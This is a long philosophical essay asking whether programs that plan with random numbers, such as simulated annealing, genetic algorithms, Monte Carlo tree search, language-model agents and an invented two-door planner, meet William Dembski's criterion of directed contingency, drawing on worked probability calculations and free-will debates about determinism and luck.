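# Can a program that plans ahead and draws random numbers show directed contingency?

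## What directed contingency means and what the question asks

Directed contingency is William Dembski's term for choice. Dembski, an American mathematician and philosopher, calls an outcome contingent when it was possible but not necessary. He divides contingent outcomes into those that occur because something selected them, which is directed contingency, and those that occur without any selection, which is blind contingency, or chance. He considers choice the defining characteristic of an intelligent agent.

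Computer programs are an awkward case for this scheme, especially programs that predict the outcome of each option and draw random numbers. Rules fix the steps of such a program, and chance supplies its random numbers. If choice is neither rule-following nor luck, the program seems to have no place for it.

Dembski's early paper *Intelligent Design as a Theory of Information* (1997) contains an exact version of the puzzle. It measures the information in an event of probability P as −log₂ P, so less probable events carry more information. Dembski takes computer programs to be fully deterministic. Given the program, its output therefore has probability 1, and since the logarithm of 1 is 0, the output adds no information to what was already in the program. A program that picks one of eight moves at random, each with probability 1/8, does add 3 bits, but they come from chance, which on Dembski's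 account is blind.

He also considers combinations of chance and necessity. He argues that one can always lay out their contributions in sequence, and that complex specified information (his name for an improbable outcome that matches an independent pattern) does not appear at any point in the sequence. He counts the probabilistic algorithms of computer science among these combinations.

This would be weaker than it looks as an argument against choice in programs. Shaking gravel in a sieve sorts it by size, although the shaking is random, the holes are fixed, and neither could sort the gravel alone. Sorting is not choosing, but the sieve shows that a process can do something that none of its steps does. Anyone who wants to rule out choice by inspecting the steps one at a time therefore has to assume that choice, unlike sorting, cannot come from parts that lack it, which is most of what is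 in dispute.

### Necessity, chance and choice

The argument depends on four terms: necessity, contingency, chance and choice. If someone lets go of a cup in mid-air, it falls by necessity, because given the circumstances nothing else could happen. A parcel's arrival on Tuesday is contingent if it could have arrived on Wednesday. When a referee tosses a coin before a match and it lands heads, that is chance. A diner who reads the menu and orders the soup makes a choice.

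Dembski's 1997 paper allows only two kinds of contingency, chance and choice. He describes chance as "blind, purposeless" and choice as "guided, purposeful". Acting purposefully requires more than selecting, so it will matter whether the definition really needs purpose. According to an essay on the Counterbalance site, the intelligent design literature sorts natural causes into chance (coin flips), necessity (the orbits of planets) and the two acting together, and places most natural objects in the third class. A program that mixes fixed rules with random numbers appears to belong in that class too.

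If someone who knew the exact force of the referee's thumb could have predicted that the coin would land heads, it is less clear that tails was possible. Whether another outcome "could have occurred" depends on which facts one holds fixed.

### The three marks of agency

The main text is a passage on pages 63 and 64 of Dembski's book *The Design Inference* (1998). The biologist Wesley Elsberry, one of his early critics, copied it out in a newsgroup post, *Dembski's Agency Triad* (1998). Nearly the same wording appears in the 1997 paper, which has "intelligent causes" where the book has "intelligent agents". The passage gives three marks by which we recognise an agent:

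- **Actualization.** One possibility actually occurred.
- **Exclusion.** There were other live possibilities, and they did not occur.
- **Specification.** The possibility that occurred matches a pattern that someone could give independently of its occurring.

Dembski compares two ways ink can end up on paper: a bottle tips over and leaves a blot, or a person writes a message with a fountain pen. Both cases have the first two marks, because the ink took one of an enormous number of possible arrangements and excluded the rest. Only the message has the third, specification, because a reader who knows the language can recognise it by a pattern that does not come from this particular sheet. The first two marks therefore establish contingency, but not whether it is directed or blind. In the book's words, specification is "the only means available to us for distinguishing choice from chance".

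Dembski uses an archer and a large blank wall to explain what makes a pattern independent. If the archer paints a target and then hits the bull's-eye, the pattern existed before the shot, and we learn something about the archer from the hit. If the archer shoots first and then paints the target around the arrow, we learn nothing, even if the arrow is in the same spot. Dembski calls this second kind of pattern a fabrication.

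The pattern doesn't have to come before the event, though. He imagines a couple whose six children each bring an anniversary present, and the presents together form a complete set of matching china. The couple had no such set in mind beforehand, but they can recognise one because they know what a set of china is independently of these presents. They rightly conclude that the children planned it together.

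Dembski applies the same scheme to animals. A psychologist decides that a rat has learned a maze when it takes the sequence of turns that leads out, which the psychologist worked out beforehand. The match must also be improbable, since a rat could get through a maze of two right turns by luck. So the definition does not require a human mind or language. Dembski lists animals, humans and extraterrestrials as beings the scheme could pick out, but he does not list machines.

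### Where the definition comes from

Dembski wrote all this for the intelligent design movement, which argues that an intelligent cause explains some features of living things better than evolution does. Mainstream scientists reject the movement's claims about biology. Dembski opens the 1997 paper by acknowledging that scientists regard intelligent design as another attempt to make creationism respectable. In *Science and Design*, an essay for the magazine First Things, he grants that most biologists think the cell's complexity only appears designed.

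One can examine the definition of choice without settling any of that. In *How Not to Detect Design*, the philosophers Fitelson, Stephens and Sober similarly judged the book's rules of inference without asking what those rules would imply about evolution. They criticized the rules severely and advised both creationists and evolutionists not to adopt the framework. But they were criticizing the procedure for inferring design from observed events, and a definition of choice could be sound even if its author's method for detecting choice is not.

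Dembski would probably resist extending his definition to software. In an interview that Mind Matters summarised in *Information, Evolution & AI* (2025), he stressed that AI is a tool and not a mind. That is evidence of his opinion, but he could be wrong about what his own definition implies.

### What choice is, and how an observer recognises it

The passage from *The Design Inference* makes two claims without separating them. It defines choice as one of several possible outcomes occurring because something selected it. It also claims that an observer can tell a choice took place because the outcome matches an independent pattern. Dembski writes there that "we never witness choice directly", which makes sense only if the choice is distinct from the pattern that reveals it. In *The Distinction Between Natural and Non-Natural Designers*, he holds that we always infer intelligence and never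 observe it, and he applies this even to his own ability to prove theorems.

Dembski does not consistently distinguish the sign of intelligent agency from agency itself. *Icons of ID* (2004), a critical essay published on the evolution blog The Panda's Thumb, compares two of his statements. On page 226 of the book he warns that design, the conclusion of his procedure, "must not be confused with intelligent agency". On page 66 he says that the same procedure pinpoints how we recognise intelligent agency. Both statements can be true if design is only a sign of agency, but then someone has to show how reliable the sign is.

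In a case from the book, Nicholas Caputo, a Democratic official in New Jersey, had the job of deciding which party came first on the ballot. He put the Democrats first in 40 of 41 elections. He said he had drawn from an urn that gave both parties equal chances, but the judges did not believe him. Fitelson and colleagues list three explanations of his record: he decided to spin a lopsided roulette wheel, he decided to toss a fair coin, or he decided to favour his own party. Dembski classes these as regularity, chance and design respectively, yet an intelligent agent makes a decision in all three.

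Suppose Caputo had tossed a fair coin each year. The order of the names would have been blind, but he would still have chosen to use a coin. Van Till, writing in the journal *Zygon*, notes that Dembski accepts that an agent can mimic chance or regularity. So a random draw within a process does not show that the whole process is blind. One also has to ask what the draw was for and what happened to its result.

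Signs can also turn up where nobody expects an agent. Elsberry objected that natural selection shows all three of the marks.

Another objection is to the definition itself. Isaak (2003), in *Index to Creationist Claims*, points out that unintelligent processes, such as the machines that pick lottery numbers, also select among possibilities. If selection means only that one possibility occurs and the others do not, he is plainly right, and any coin toss satisfies the definition. Dembski's natural reply would be that the lottery machine shows blind contingency: ball 17 comes out, but not because it is number 17. That reply depends entirely on the meaning of "directed", which he does not fully explain. In *What's the Relation Between Intelligence and Information?*, on Mind Matters (2024), he contrasts a rock that falls in a certain spot with a rock that someone deliberately puts there. He then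 asks how we can tell the difference, and refers the reader to his method of detection. He does not say what the difference is, beyond using the word "deliberately".

To tell whether a program shows directed contingency, we have to know whether its output occurred because something favoured it over the alternatives. An output that fits a pattern isn't enough to establish this. It is easier to check in programs than in rats or ballot officials, because we can inspect how a program works.

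### Terms for describing a program

A stochastic program is one whose output depends on random or pseudorandom numbers as well as on its ordinary input. Pseudorandom numbers look random, but a fixed rule generates the whole sequence from a starting number, the seed, so the same seed always yields the same sequence. Players of video games with randomly generated maps use this to share a map by sharing its seed. A program can also take its numbers from a physical source, such as electrical noise in a circuit, which has no seed. Dembski's remark that programs are fully deterministic therefore holds for a program together with its input and seed, but does not obviously hold for one that reads its numbers from noise.

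A model is the part of a program that predicts what would follow from an action not yet taken. A phone's route planner has one, since it estimates how long the drive would take by each road. Foresight means selecting an action because of what a model predicts it will lead to. A planner that only prints its estimates has a model but no foresight. A simple thermostat has neither, because it switches the heating on below a certain temperature without predicting anything about the room. This thin sense of foresight leaves out consciousness and understanding, which some readers will want to include, but it is useful because one can check whether a program meets it.

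Dembski sometimes uses "intelligence" to mean ability at a particular task, which comes in degrees. In his slides *Intelligence Metrics* (2023), he compares a neighbour's dog, which can open doors with lever handles, with himself, who can also manage knobs and sliding doors, and with locksmiths, who can open more doors still. He treats these as differences in intelligence at opening doors. But in the 2024 essay he also derives "intelligence" from the Latin for "choosing between", which makes it nearly a synonym for choice. A chess program may beat every human player, and so rank very high in the first sense, but whether it chooses anything remains an open question.

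An agent intends an outcome when it acts for the sake of that outcome, though theories differ over what this requires. An agent can predict an outcome of its action without intending it. A woman who drives to the hospital to visit her brother knows that the trip will wear her tyres a little, but she does not drive in order to wear them. A program could likewise predict an outcome, and even bring it about, without that outcome being the program's purpose.

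Agency is the capacity to act for goals, and philosophers disagree about what else it requires. The rat in the maze suggests that it does not require great intelligence. Dembski proposes that choice reveals agency. If a program showed directed contingency, one could still ask whether that makes the program an agent or only shows that his criterion is too broad.

The question has four parts, which build on one another. First, could the program have produced a different outcome, and in what sense of "could"? Second, if it could have, did something direct it to the outcome it produced, or did that outcome result only from the random numbers? One can look for direction in the results alone, or change the goal and see whether the behaviour changes with it. Third, if there was direction, did it work through foresight, so that the program took the action because of what its model predicted? Fourth,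 did the selection serve the program's own goal or that of the people who wrote and use it?

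## How programs search and plan with random numbers

Whether a program's output is directed depends a good deal on how the program uses random numbers. In some programs a random number determines the output, while in others it only helps produce an estimate that the program then acts on. Someone who sees only the output can't tell these cases apart, so one has to go through each method step by step and identify what the random numbers do, where in the program the goal is, and whether the program predicts what an option would lead to before taking it.

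### Random search

Suppose a delivery van has to visit twenty addresses and its owner wants a short route. The van could visit them in about 2.4 quintillion different orders. A computer that checked a billion orders a second would need about 77 years to check them all.

Random search is the simplest way around this. The program draws an order at random, adds up the distances, and compares the total with the shortest so far. It keeps the shorter route and draws again until time runs out. If one route in a thousand would satisfy the owner, a thousand draws have a 63% chance of including at least one.

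All the candidates come from the random numbers. The goal, a short route, is in the code that adds up and compares the distances. It affects which candidate the program keeps but not what the program draws next, so the thousandth draw is no better on average than the first. The final route is still not arbitrary, because the program returned it for being shorter than the other 999.

### Simulated annealing

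Metalworkers anneal a metal by heating it and letting it cool slowly, so that its atoms settle into an orderly arrangement. Kirkpatrick, Gelatt and Vecchi (1983), in *Optimization by Simulated Annealing*, built a search method on a detailed analogy with this process. The program starts from any route and makes a small random change, such as reversing the order of a few consecutive stops. If the change makes the route shorter, the program keeps it. If the change makes the route longer, the program keeps it with probability

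exp(−ΔE/T)

where ΔE is the increase in cost (here, the extra distance) and T is a number called the temperature. If a change adds one kilometre, the program keeps it 90% of the time at T = 10, 37% of the time at T = 1, and about once in 22,000 times at T = 0.1. The program starts with a high temperature and lowers it gradually.

The program sometimes accepts a longer route because, if it accepted only improvements, it could get stuck on a bad route that every small change makes worse. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis (1992), in *Simulated Annealing*, describe the method as a local search with occasional moves to worse solutions, which one hopes will help it escape from such routes.

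The lecture slides *Metropolis method in the canonical ensemble and simulated annealing* include a short program that draws two random numbers at every step. The program uses one to choose a change to try and compares the other with exp(−ΔE/T) to decide whether to keep that change. Some later versions of the method drop the second draw and accept any worsening below a threshold that falls over time, so chance is not essential to that part of the method.

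Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested annealing on routes through as many as 6,000 cities. Always going to the nearest unvisited city gave an average step of about 1.12 in their units. Annealing reduced this to 0.95 or less, about 15% shorter. In another experiment, they placed the cities in nine clusters separated by empty gaps. At high temperatures, the route within each cluster was disordered, but long trips across the gaps were already becoming rare. Below T = 0.8 the route had as few long trips as possible, and below T = 0.4 only the small-scale order of the cities still changed. Although every change was random, the search settled the large-scale structure first and the details later.

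The goal is in the cost function, the code that measures the length of the route. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis note that at infinite temperature the search becomes a random walk. The program then accepts every change, since exp(−ΔE/T) is 1. It may still compute the cost function at every step, but the result has no effect on where the search goes. So finding a goal in a program's code doesn't show that the goal directs anything.

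Annealing computes the length of a changed route before accepting it, but computes nothing about the routes it could reach from there. It accepts a longer route if the random number is low enough. This often leads to a shorter route later, but annealing doesn't work out whether it will before accepting the longer one.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues, who invented the method, wrote that it had arrived "almost uninstructed" at a solution that might seem to require human intelligence. By their own account, though, a person has to supply a way of describing the possible solutions, a random generator of changes, a function that measures how good a solution is, and a schedule for the temperature. The function gives the program its goal. They say that deciding what to include in it, and inventing good changes, take insight into the problem.

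Having a goal also doesn't guarantee that the search reaches it. Mathematicians have proved that annealing finds the best solution with a probability that approaches 1 if the temperature falls slowly enough. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis consider this kind of analysis largely irrelevant in practice, because it doesn't show that annealing is better than checking every possibility. In the practical results they review, annealing was at best about 5% better than the traditional algorithms at splitting a network into two parts, and it consistently did worse than a well-known specialised method at finding routes.

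### Genetic algorithms

A genetic algorithm imitates natural selection, working on a population of candidates at once. *The Gopher Grounds* (2021) describes using one to breed imaginary gopher traps. Each trap is a small grid with food inside. Nine of its tiles can vary, and each can be bare floor, or a piece of wire or a laser in various thicknesses and orientations. That makes 91 possibilities per tile and about 4.28 × 10¹⁷ possible traps.

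The algorithm starts with 20 random traps and gives each a fitness score. To make a new trap, it draws two parents, and a trap with twice the fitness of another is twice as likely to be drawn. It joins a piece of one parent to a piece of the other and then changes one tile at random. Once it has made 20 new traps, they replace the old ones and the process repeats. After 10,000 generations, the algorithm returns the fittest trap from any generation.

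The algorithm uses random numbers at nearly every step, including when it creates the starting population, draws parents, joins them and changes a tile. Most of these draws don't depend on the goal. A random change can replace a vital laser as easily as a useless piece of wire. The goal affects the search through the fitness function, which weights the draw of parents and determines which trap the algorithm returns.

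The team ran the same algorithm 100 times with each of five fitness functions. When the function rewarded deadliness, every resulting trap killed every gopher that entered it in the tests. These traps looked like a jumble because a couple of lasers at the entrance could kill every gopher and the function didn't penalize useless tiles. When the function rewarded tidy wiring, many traps looked well made, but 88% of them never killed anything. When it assigned scores at random, the traps were indistinguishable from random ones.

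Another fitness function rewarded traps for resembling a target trap, which the team had picked at random beforehand. The resulting traps again looked random, and the team concluded that structure in a fitness function doesn't help unless it points in a meaningful direction. The traps' appearance is weak evidence for this, because the target was itself random and the traps would have looked random even if they had matched it exactly.

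### Scoring a candidate and simulating an action

Random search, annealing and genetic algorithms all produce a candidate first and score it afterwards. Scoring measures something that already exists, if only in the computer's memory, whereas simulation works out what would happen if the program did something it has not done. A program can therefore find a good candidate without predicting the effects of any action, just as a cook who doesn't know what salt does can make good soup by cooking a hundred pots at random, tasting each and serving the best one.

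A score can contain a prediction, which makes the distinction less clean. The deadliness of a trap depends on what would happen to a gopher that walked in, and the length of a route is a prediction of how far the van would drive. Whether such a program has foresight therefore depends on which of its actions we consider. Annealing doesn't predict where its next change of route will lead the search. But if the program also steers the van, and sends it down a route because that route came out shortest, it chooses the drive because of a prediction about the drive. If the program only prints the route, it takes no such action, and any foresight about the drive belongs to the person who reads the printout.

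### Monte Carlo tree search

Game programs must commit to a move before they know how the game will go, so they depend more on prediction. Monte Carlo tree search plays out many imaginary games from the current position and uses the results to choose a real move. Świechowski, Godlewski and colleagues (2021) report in *Monte Carlo Tree Search* that the method raised programs for the board game Go from the level of an average amateur to that of an advanced one.

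In its basic form, the method needs only the rules, with no knowledge of strategy. Świechowski and colleagues set these rules out as a list of possible states, the actions available in each, a function that gives the probability of each next state after an action, and a reward. The probability function is the model, since it predicts what would follow from a move. The reward defines the goal. In the scheme Winands describes in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, a win counts 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. A programmer could make the program play to lose by swapping the values for a win and a loss, without changing the rules of the game.

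The program stores the positions it has looked at as a tree, with the current position at the root and a branch for each move. Browne, Powley and colleagues (2012), in *A Survey of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods*, divide each round of the search into four steps:

1. **Selection.** Starting from the root, the program follows the most promising branches until it reaches a position with moves that it has not yet tried.
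2. **Expansion.** It adds one of those moves to the tree.
3. **Simulation.** It plays the game to the end from there, in the simplest version by making random moves for both sides. This is a rollout.
4. **Backpropagation.** It records the result at every position that it passed through on the way.

"Most promising" needs a definition. If the program always followed the branch with the best average so far, one unlucky rollout could make it abandon a good move for ever. The usual remedy is a rule called UCB1, which Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer devised for a gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. The program follows the move with the highest value of

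mean value + c × √(ln N / n)

where N is the number of times it has visited the position, n is the number of times it has tried this move from there, and c is a constant. The second term is large for moves that the program has seldom tried, and it shrinks as n grows.

Suppose the program has visited a position 100 times, trying move A 90 times with a mean of 0.6 and move B 10 times with a mean of 0.4. With c = √2, the value in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer, 2002), A scores 0.92 and B scores 1.36, so the program tries B next. With c = 0.4, which Winands gives as an example, A scores 0.69 and B scores 0.67, so the program tries A.

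Auer and colleagues call this rule a deterministic policy. It makes the program try neglected moves by arithmetic alone, which shows that trying out alternatives doesn't require randomness, although people often confuse the two. Chance enters mainly through the rollouts, and also when the program breaks a tie or picks which untried move to add.

When its time is up, the program makes the move with the best average or the one it has tried most often. These are usually the same move. The Go program Erica kept searching when they differed, which raised its winning rate against another program from 47% to 55%, according to Browne and colleagues. In both versions, the program uses random numbers to play out imaginary games, then chooses its actual move from the totals rather than at random.

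The totals depend on luck, so a program may make a different move in the same position if it starts from a different seed. But Browne and colleagues cite a proof by Kocsis and Szepesvári that the probability of choosing an inferior move approaches zero as the number of simulated games grows. In practice, limited time restricts how many games the program can simulate, and the method does worse in chess, where one careless move can lose the game within a few turns.

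The rollouts don't have to be random, and a program can skip them entirely. *Bayesian optimization for backpropagation in Monte-Carlo tree search* (2020) notes that an evaluation function such as a neural network can supplement or replace them. *Beyond Games* (2023), a review of such systems, accordingly calls the third step evaluation instead of simulation. A program that skips rollouts still simulates the moves in its tree, but it estimates the value of the last position without playing on.

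### Language-model agents

A language model is a neural network that takes text and gives a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. A program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. For example, if three tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the program draws a number between 0 and 1 and takes the most probable token when the number is below 0.7. A setting called temperature, which works much as it does in annealing, controls how often the program draws less probable tokens. At a temperature of 0.5, the three probabilities become 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. At a temperature close to zero, the program almost always takes the most probable token.

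This use of chance differs from the one in tree search because the random draw selects the output directly, rather than contributing to an estimate that is then used to choose it, though the network has already made some outputs far more likely than others.

A language-model agent is a program that runs such a model in a loop and carries out the commands the model writes. If asked to book a train for Friday, the agent might write a plan to look up the trains, compare the prices and buy a ticket. It then issues a command to look up the trains and adds the reply to its text. If the morning train is full, it may write a new plan. Because the plan is part of the text, it can affect the probability of every later token.

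The goal is partly in the user's request, which is easy to find and change, and partly in tendencies the network acquired in training, which nobody can locate in a particular line of code. The agent may also predict consequences. For example, it might write that the 9:10 train would arrive too late for the meeting, and then book an earlier one. This looks like evaluating an option before acting, but one would have to show that the booking depended on what the agent wrote. Whether a network also looks ahead without writing anything down is a separate empirical question. Some agents instead generate several complete answers and use another model to pick the best, which is again a way of scoring candidates.

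### The two-door program

These systems are too large for anyone to work out their behaviour by hand, so this report uses a much smaller, invented program with the relevant features. All of its figures come from arithmetic, not from an experiment.

The program is in front of a left door and a right door, with a left room and a right room behind them. Each door leads to the room on its own side in 80% of attempts and to the opposite room in 20%. The goal is in the right room, so the right door leads to it in 80% of attempts and the left door in 20%.

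The program's model contains these percentages, and the program also stores the goal's location, which a person has to supply. In *Not a Free Lunch But a Box of Chocolates*, Wein (2002) reports that Dembski credits any design in a computer's output to the computer's creator. Before acting, the program simulates going through each door n times. In each simulation, it draws a random number to determine which room it would reach, and counts a success if the goal is there. It then takes the door with more successes, or picks one at random if they are tied. The random numbers can come from a seeded generator or from electrical noise.

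Browne and colleagues call this flat Monte Carlo, which samples the options equally and builds no tree. Although the method is crude, they say programs of this type have played bridge and Scrabble at world-champion level.

One can calculate how often the program takes the right door. Say that a rollout favours the right door if it is a success through the right door or a failure through the left one. Both have a probability of 0.8. There are 2n rollouts in all, and the right door has more successes exactly when more than n of them favour it. If K is the number that favour it, then

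P(right door) = P(K > n) + ½ P(K = n)

where the last term is for ties. With n = 1 there are two rollouts. Both favour the right door with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. They disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, and the coin gives the right door half of these cases. The total is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80. With n = 3 the sum is 0.901 + 0.041 = 0.942, and with n = 5 it is 0.967 + 0.013 = 0.980. With n = 0 there is nothing to compare, and only the coin is left.

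The right door leads to the goal four times in five, and the wrong door one time in five. If p is the chance of taking the right door, the chance of reaching the goal is 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p).

| Rollouts per door (n) | Chance of taking the right door | Chance of reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.942 | 0.765 |
| 5 | 0.980 | 0.788 |

More rollouts bring the chance of success closer to 0.8 but never above it, because they reduce the program's mistakes about which door to take, not the uncertainty behind the door. The version with n = 0 contains the same model and goal as the others but uses neither.

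### Three programs for comparison

The left-door program always takes the left door. It has no model or goal and draws no random numbers, and it reaches the goal 20% of the time.

The trial-and-error learner has no model either, but it records the proportion of its real attempts through each door that reached the goal. Under what Auer and colleagues call the ε-greedy rule, it takes the door with the better record with probability 1 − ε and picks a door at random with probability ε. On its first attempt it has no record, so it takes either door with equal probability. Once it has enough experience to rank the doors correctly, with ε set to 0.1, it takes the right door 95% of the time and reaches the goal 77% of the time. It would do slightly better if ε shrank over time, as Auer and colleagues recommend, because a fixed ε makes it go on trying the worse door for ever. The program stores nothing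 about which room a door leads to or where the goal is, though its record could be read as a forecast. It gets its information by walking through real doors, not by simulating them as the two-door program does.

The exact planner has the same model and goal as the two-door program but doesn't use rollouts or draw random numbers. It multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results, a method that Browne and colleagues call expectimax. If reaching the goal is worth 1 and missing it 0, the right door is worth 0.8 and the left door 0.2. The exact planner therefore takes the right door every time and reaches the goal in 80% of attempts.

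With two doors, the program doesn't need rollouts because it could compute the answer directly. Rollouts become useful when there are too many possibilities to add up. If the program had to pass through twenty pairs of doors in a row, there would be about a trillion possible sequences of doors and rooms, and running a few thousand rollouts would take far less computation than listing them all.

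## Testing for alternatives: could the program have done otherwise?

Suppose the two-door program runs one rollout per door, the goal is in the right-hand room, and the program has just taken the right-hand door. Dembski counts an outcome as a choice only if there were other live possibilities, so it matters whether the program could have taken the left-hand door instead. That depends on what one holds fixed.

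### Three meanings of "could have"

In the strictest sense, the program could have done otherwise only if it could have chosen a different door given exactly the same physical past, down to the last particle. Philosophers who argue about determinism have this sense in mind. Müller and Briegel (2018), in *A Stochastic Process Model for Free Agency under Indeterminism*, define determinism as the claim that there is now only one real possibility for how the future turns out, and indeterminism as the claim that there is more than one.

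One can instead hold the program and its goal fixed and vary the random numbers. On this test, the program could have taken the left door if some other seed would have sent it there. Or one can change the goal or the situation. On that test, the program could have gone left if putting the goal in the left room would have sent it there.

Once a pseudorandom version of the program has its seed, the past determines which door it takes. If the seed came from the computer's clock, the door depended on when somebody pressed a key, and any openness lay in that person's behaviour, not in the program. Other seeds can change the result, since about one in five sends the program left. Changing the goal also matters. If the goal is in the left room, the program takes the left door 80% of the time.

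A version that reads electrical noise reacts in the same way to different numbers and a different goal. It may also have an alternative in the strictest sense, if the past does not determine the next noise reading. In *Reframing the Free Will Debate*, Potter, Ellis and Mitchell (2025) argue that the universe is not deterministic. Müller and Briegel think there are good reasons to agree but doubt that any observation could settle the matter, because looking back shows only the one outcome that happened. Quantum mechanics has both indeterministic interpretations and a deterministic one, Bohmian mechanics.

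The exact planner draws no random numbers, so repeating the same past or changing a seed would not make it choose differently. But it takes the other door whenever someone moves the goal.

| Program | Same past, other door? | Other random numbers, other door? | Goal moved, other door? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-door program, pseudorandom | No, once it has its seed | Sometimes | Usually |
| Two-door program, physical noise | Yes, if the noise is indeterministic | Sometimes | Usually |
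| Coin only (n = 0), physical noise | Yes, if the noise is indeterministic | Half the time | Only by luck |
| Exact planner | No | No | Always |
| Left-door program | No | No | No |

An open past is neither necessary nor sufficient for a choice to depend on a goal. The exact planner follows the goal wherever the goal moves, even though it has no open past. The coin-only version may have an open past, but its choices don't depend on the goal.

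Dembski probably has the strictest meaning in mind, since he says that a deterministic program adds no information. But his own examples don't establish that alternatives were possible in that sense. A psychologist who watches a rat leave a maze sees that it could have taken other turns but didn't. Nobody checks whether the state of the rat's brain allowed it to take them. If his scheme applies to the rat without that check, it is hard to see why a program should have to pass it.

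The exact planner also has alternatives in a weaker sense, because it works out a value for each door before it takes one. Briegel and Müller (2015), in *A Chance for Attributable Agency*, use "option" in roughly this way, for an alternative that an agent can explore in simulation before it acts, and they say this doesn't require consciousness.

However, it is a weak test to ask only whether an action depends on the situation. A thermostat would have stayed off if the room had been warmer, yet it is Müller and Briegel's standard example of something that is not a free agent. So a program that would have acted differently with another goal has passed a necessary but not sufficient test.

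### Changing the noise source

Two copies of the two-door program could differ only in their source of random numbers, with one using a seeded generator and the other a physical noise source. If the noise source happened to produce exactly the same numbers as the generator, both copies would simulate the same rooms, count the same successes and take the same door. If only one copy made a choice, the difference would have to lie in where its numbers came from, even though no later step of either program depended on their origin.

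Some philosophers would accept that consequence. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen argued in 1983 that if determinism is true, our acts follow from the laws of nature and the remote past, neither of which is up to us. Someone who finds this convincing will say that the seeded copy never had a choice. They needn't say that the noisy copy did, because indeterminism could be necessary for choice without being enough. If they do, they have to accept that a technician can remove a program's capacity to choose by unplugging one component, without changing how it weighs its options or how often it succeeds.

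Briegel and Müller believe the world is indeterministic and doubt that agency makes sense in a deterministic one. Even so, they concede that the ultimate source of an agent's random numbers is unimportant for its behaviour, and that an agent using pseudorandom numbers would act similarly to one using truly random numbers in most situations. They leave open how one might design a test to distinguish the two.

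The source of the random numbers matters when someone is trying to predict them. Briegel and Müller mention that the American standards agency advised people to stop using one pseudorandom generator, Dual_EC_DRBG, and that online casinos advertise quantum random numbers as a security feature. A casino has good reason to worry, but its concern is what customers can find out, so swapping the source should not by itself change a verdict on whether the two-door program directs its choice.

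### How much of the choice depends on the goal

One can measure how much of the program's behaviour depends on the goal and how much on chance. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin to put the goal in the left or the right room and tells the program which. Let G be the goal's side and A the door that the program takes. An observer who knows nothing about either is uncertain by 1 bit about the door. Learning where the goal is removes some of that uncertainty:

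I(A;G) = H(A) − H(A|G)

Here H(A) is the uncertainty about the door beforehand, H(A|G) is what remains after learning the goal's side, and I(A;G), the mutual information, is the part that the goal accounts for. If p is the chance that the program takes the door on the goal's side, then

H(A|G) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

With n = 1, p is 0.8 and the remainder is 0.8 × 0.322 + 0.2 × 2.322 = 0.722 bits. The goal accounts for the other 0.278 bits.

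| Program | Random numbers drawn, on average | Due to the goal, I(A;G) | Left to chance, H(A\|G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| n = 1 | 2.3 | 0.278 | 0.722 |
| n = 3 | 6.1 | 0.681 | 0.319 |
| n = 5 | 10.0 | 0.861 | 0.139 |
| Exact planner | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Better planning leaves less of the program's choice to chance, so randomness is not what makes contingency directed. The version with five rollouts per door draws ten times as many random numbers as the coin-only version, but it leaves only about a seventh as much of its choice to chance, because it averages the numbers into an estimate instead of acting on any one of them. The count of random numbers a program draws therefore doesn't measure how random its choices are. The exact planner draws no random numbers and leaves nothing to chance.

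The goal determines the same share of the choice whether the program uses a seeded generator or a noise source. With a seeded generator, the seed determines the rest. If the seed counts as part of the program, Dembski's result that the output adds nothing applies again, but the share that depends on the goal doesn't change.

Mutual information shows how far the choice varies with the goal, but one needs to know separately whether it varies towards the goal. A program that always took the door on the opposite side from the goal would also score a full bit, since the goal would completely determine its choice. And if the goal never moved, I(A;G) would be zero for every program, even the exact planner.

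*Causal potency of consciousness in the physical world* (2023) measures freedom in the opposite way. It defines the amount of free will in a choice as its entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, which is greatest when the agent has no bias towards any outcome. With the goal in the right room, the coin-only version would have 1 bit of free will per attempt, the version with five rollouts 0.139 bits, and the exact planner none. The amounts add up over repeated choices, so the five-rollout version would need about 72 attempts to accumulate as much free will as ten coin tosses. Entropy may be a reasonable measure of how open an outcome is, but it is backwards as a measure of choice, because a program would lose free will every time it got better at finding its goal.

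*The Disutility of Indeterminism* makes a similar objection to an earlier defence of free will by Potter and Mitchell. It notes that, on their view, small-scale indeterminism has to be constrained before an agent can have control at the larger scale. It concludes that Potter and Mitchell haven't shown that an open future makes agents any more responsible than they would be in a deterministic world.

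### The luck objection

If chance only gets in the way of direction, undetermined choices look like a problem for anyone who thinks freedom requires them. This is the luck objection. In van Inwagen's version, if an agent's acts are undetermined, then how the agent acts is a matter of chance, and someone whose acts are a matter of chance can hardly be said to have free will. Shabo quotes and rebuilds this version in *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*.

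Van Inwagen supports this with a thought experiment, usually known as the rollback or replay argument. Alice must decide whether to lie or tell the truth, and she tells the truth. God then repeatedly returns the universe to its state just before her decision and lets it run again. In the passage that Peped's *Van Inwagen’s Libertarianism* quotes, she has told the truth 493 times and lied 508 times after 1,001 replays. Van Inwagen expects anyone watching to become convinced that the outcome of the next replay is a matter of chance. The original decision was no different from a replay, so it was a matter of chance too.

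Pruss (2022) lists three possible results of a very large number of replays. The proportion of replays in which the agent makes a given choice could settle at some number between 0 and 1, the agent could do the same thing every time, or the proportion could keep changing. For the noisy two-door program with n = 1, the proportion of replays in which it takes the right door would settle at 0.8. The exact planner would take the right door every time. The seeded program would also take the same door every time, since the replay restores its seed, but for one seed in five that would be the wrong door.

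According to Shabo, the philosopher Laura Ekstrom replied that van Inwagen uses "chance" in two senses. An event is a matter of chance in the first sense if its probability beforehand was less than 1, and in the second if it happens without intention or purpose. Undetermined actions are chancy in the first sense, but only chance in the second sense rules out free will. Ekstrom's distinction is close to Dembski's distinction between contingency in general and blind contingency. The five-rollout version of the program had a 0.98 probability of taking the door it took, so its choice was chancy in Ekstrom's first sense, but it still took that door because that door had more simulated successes.

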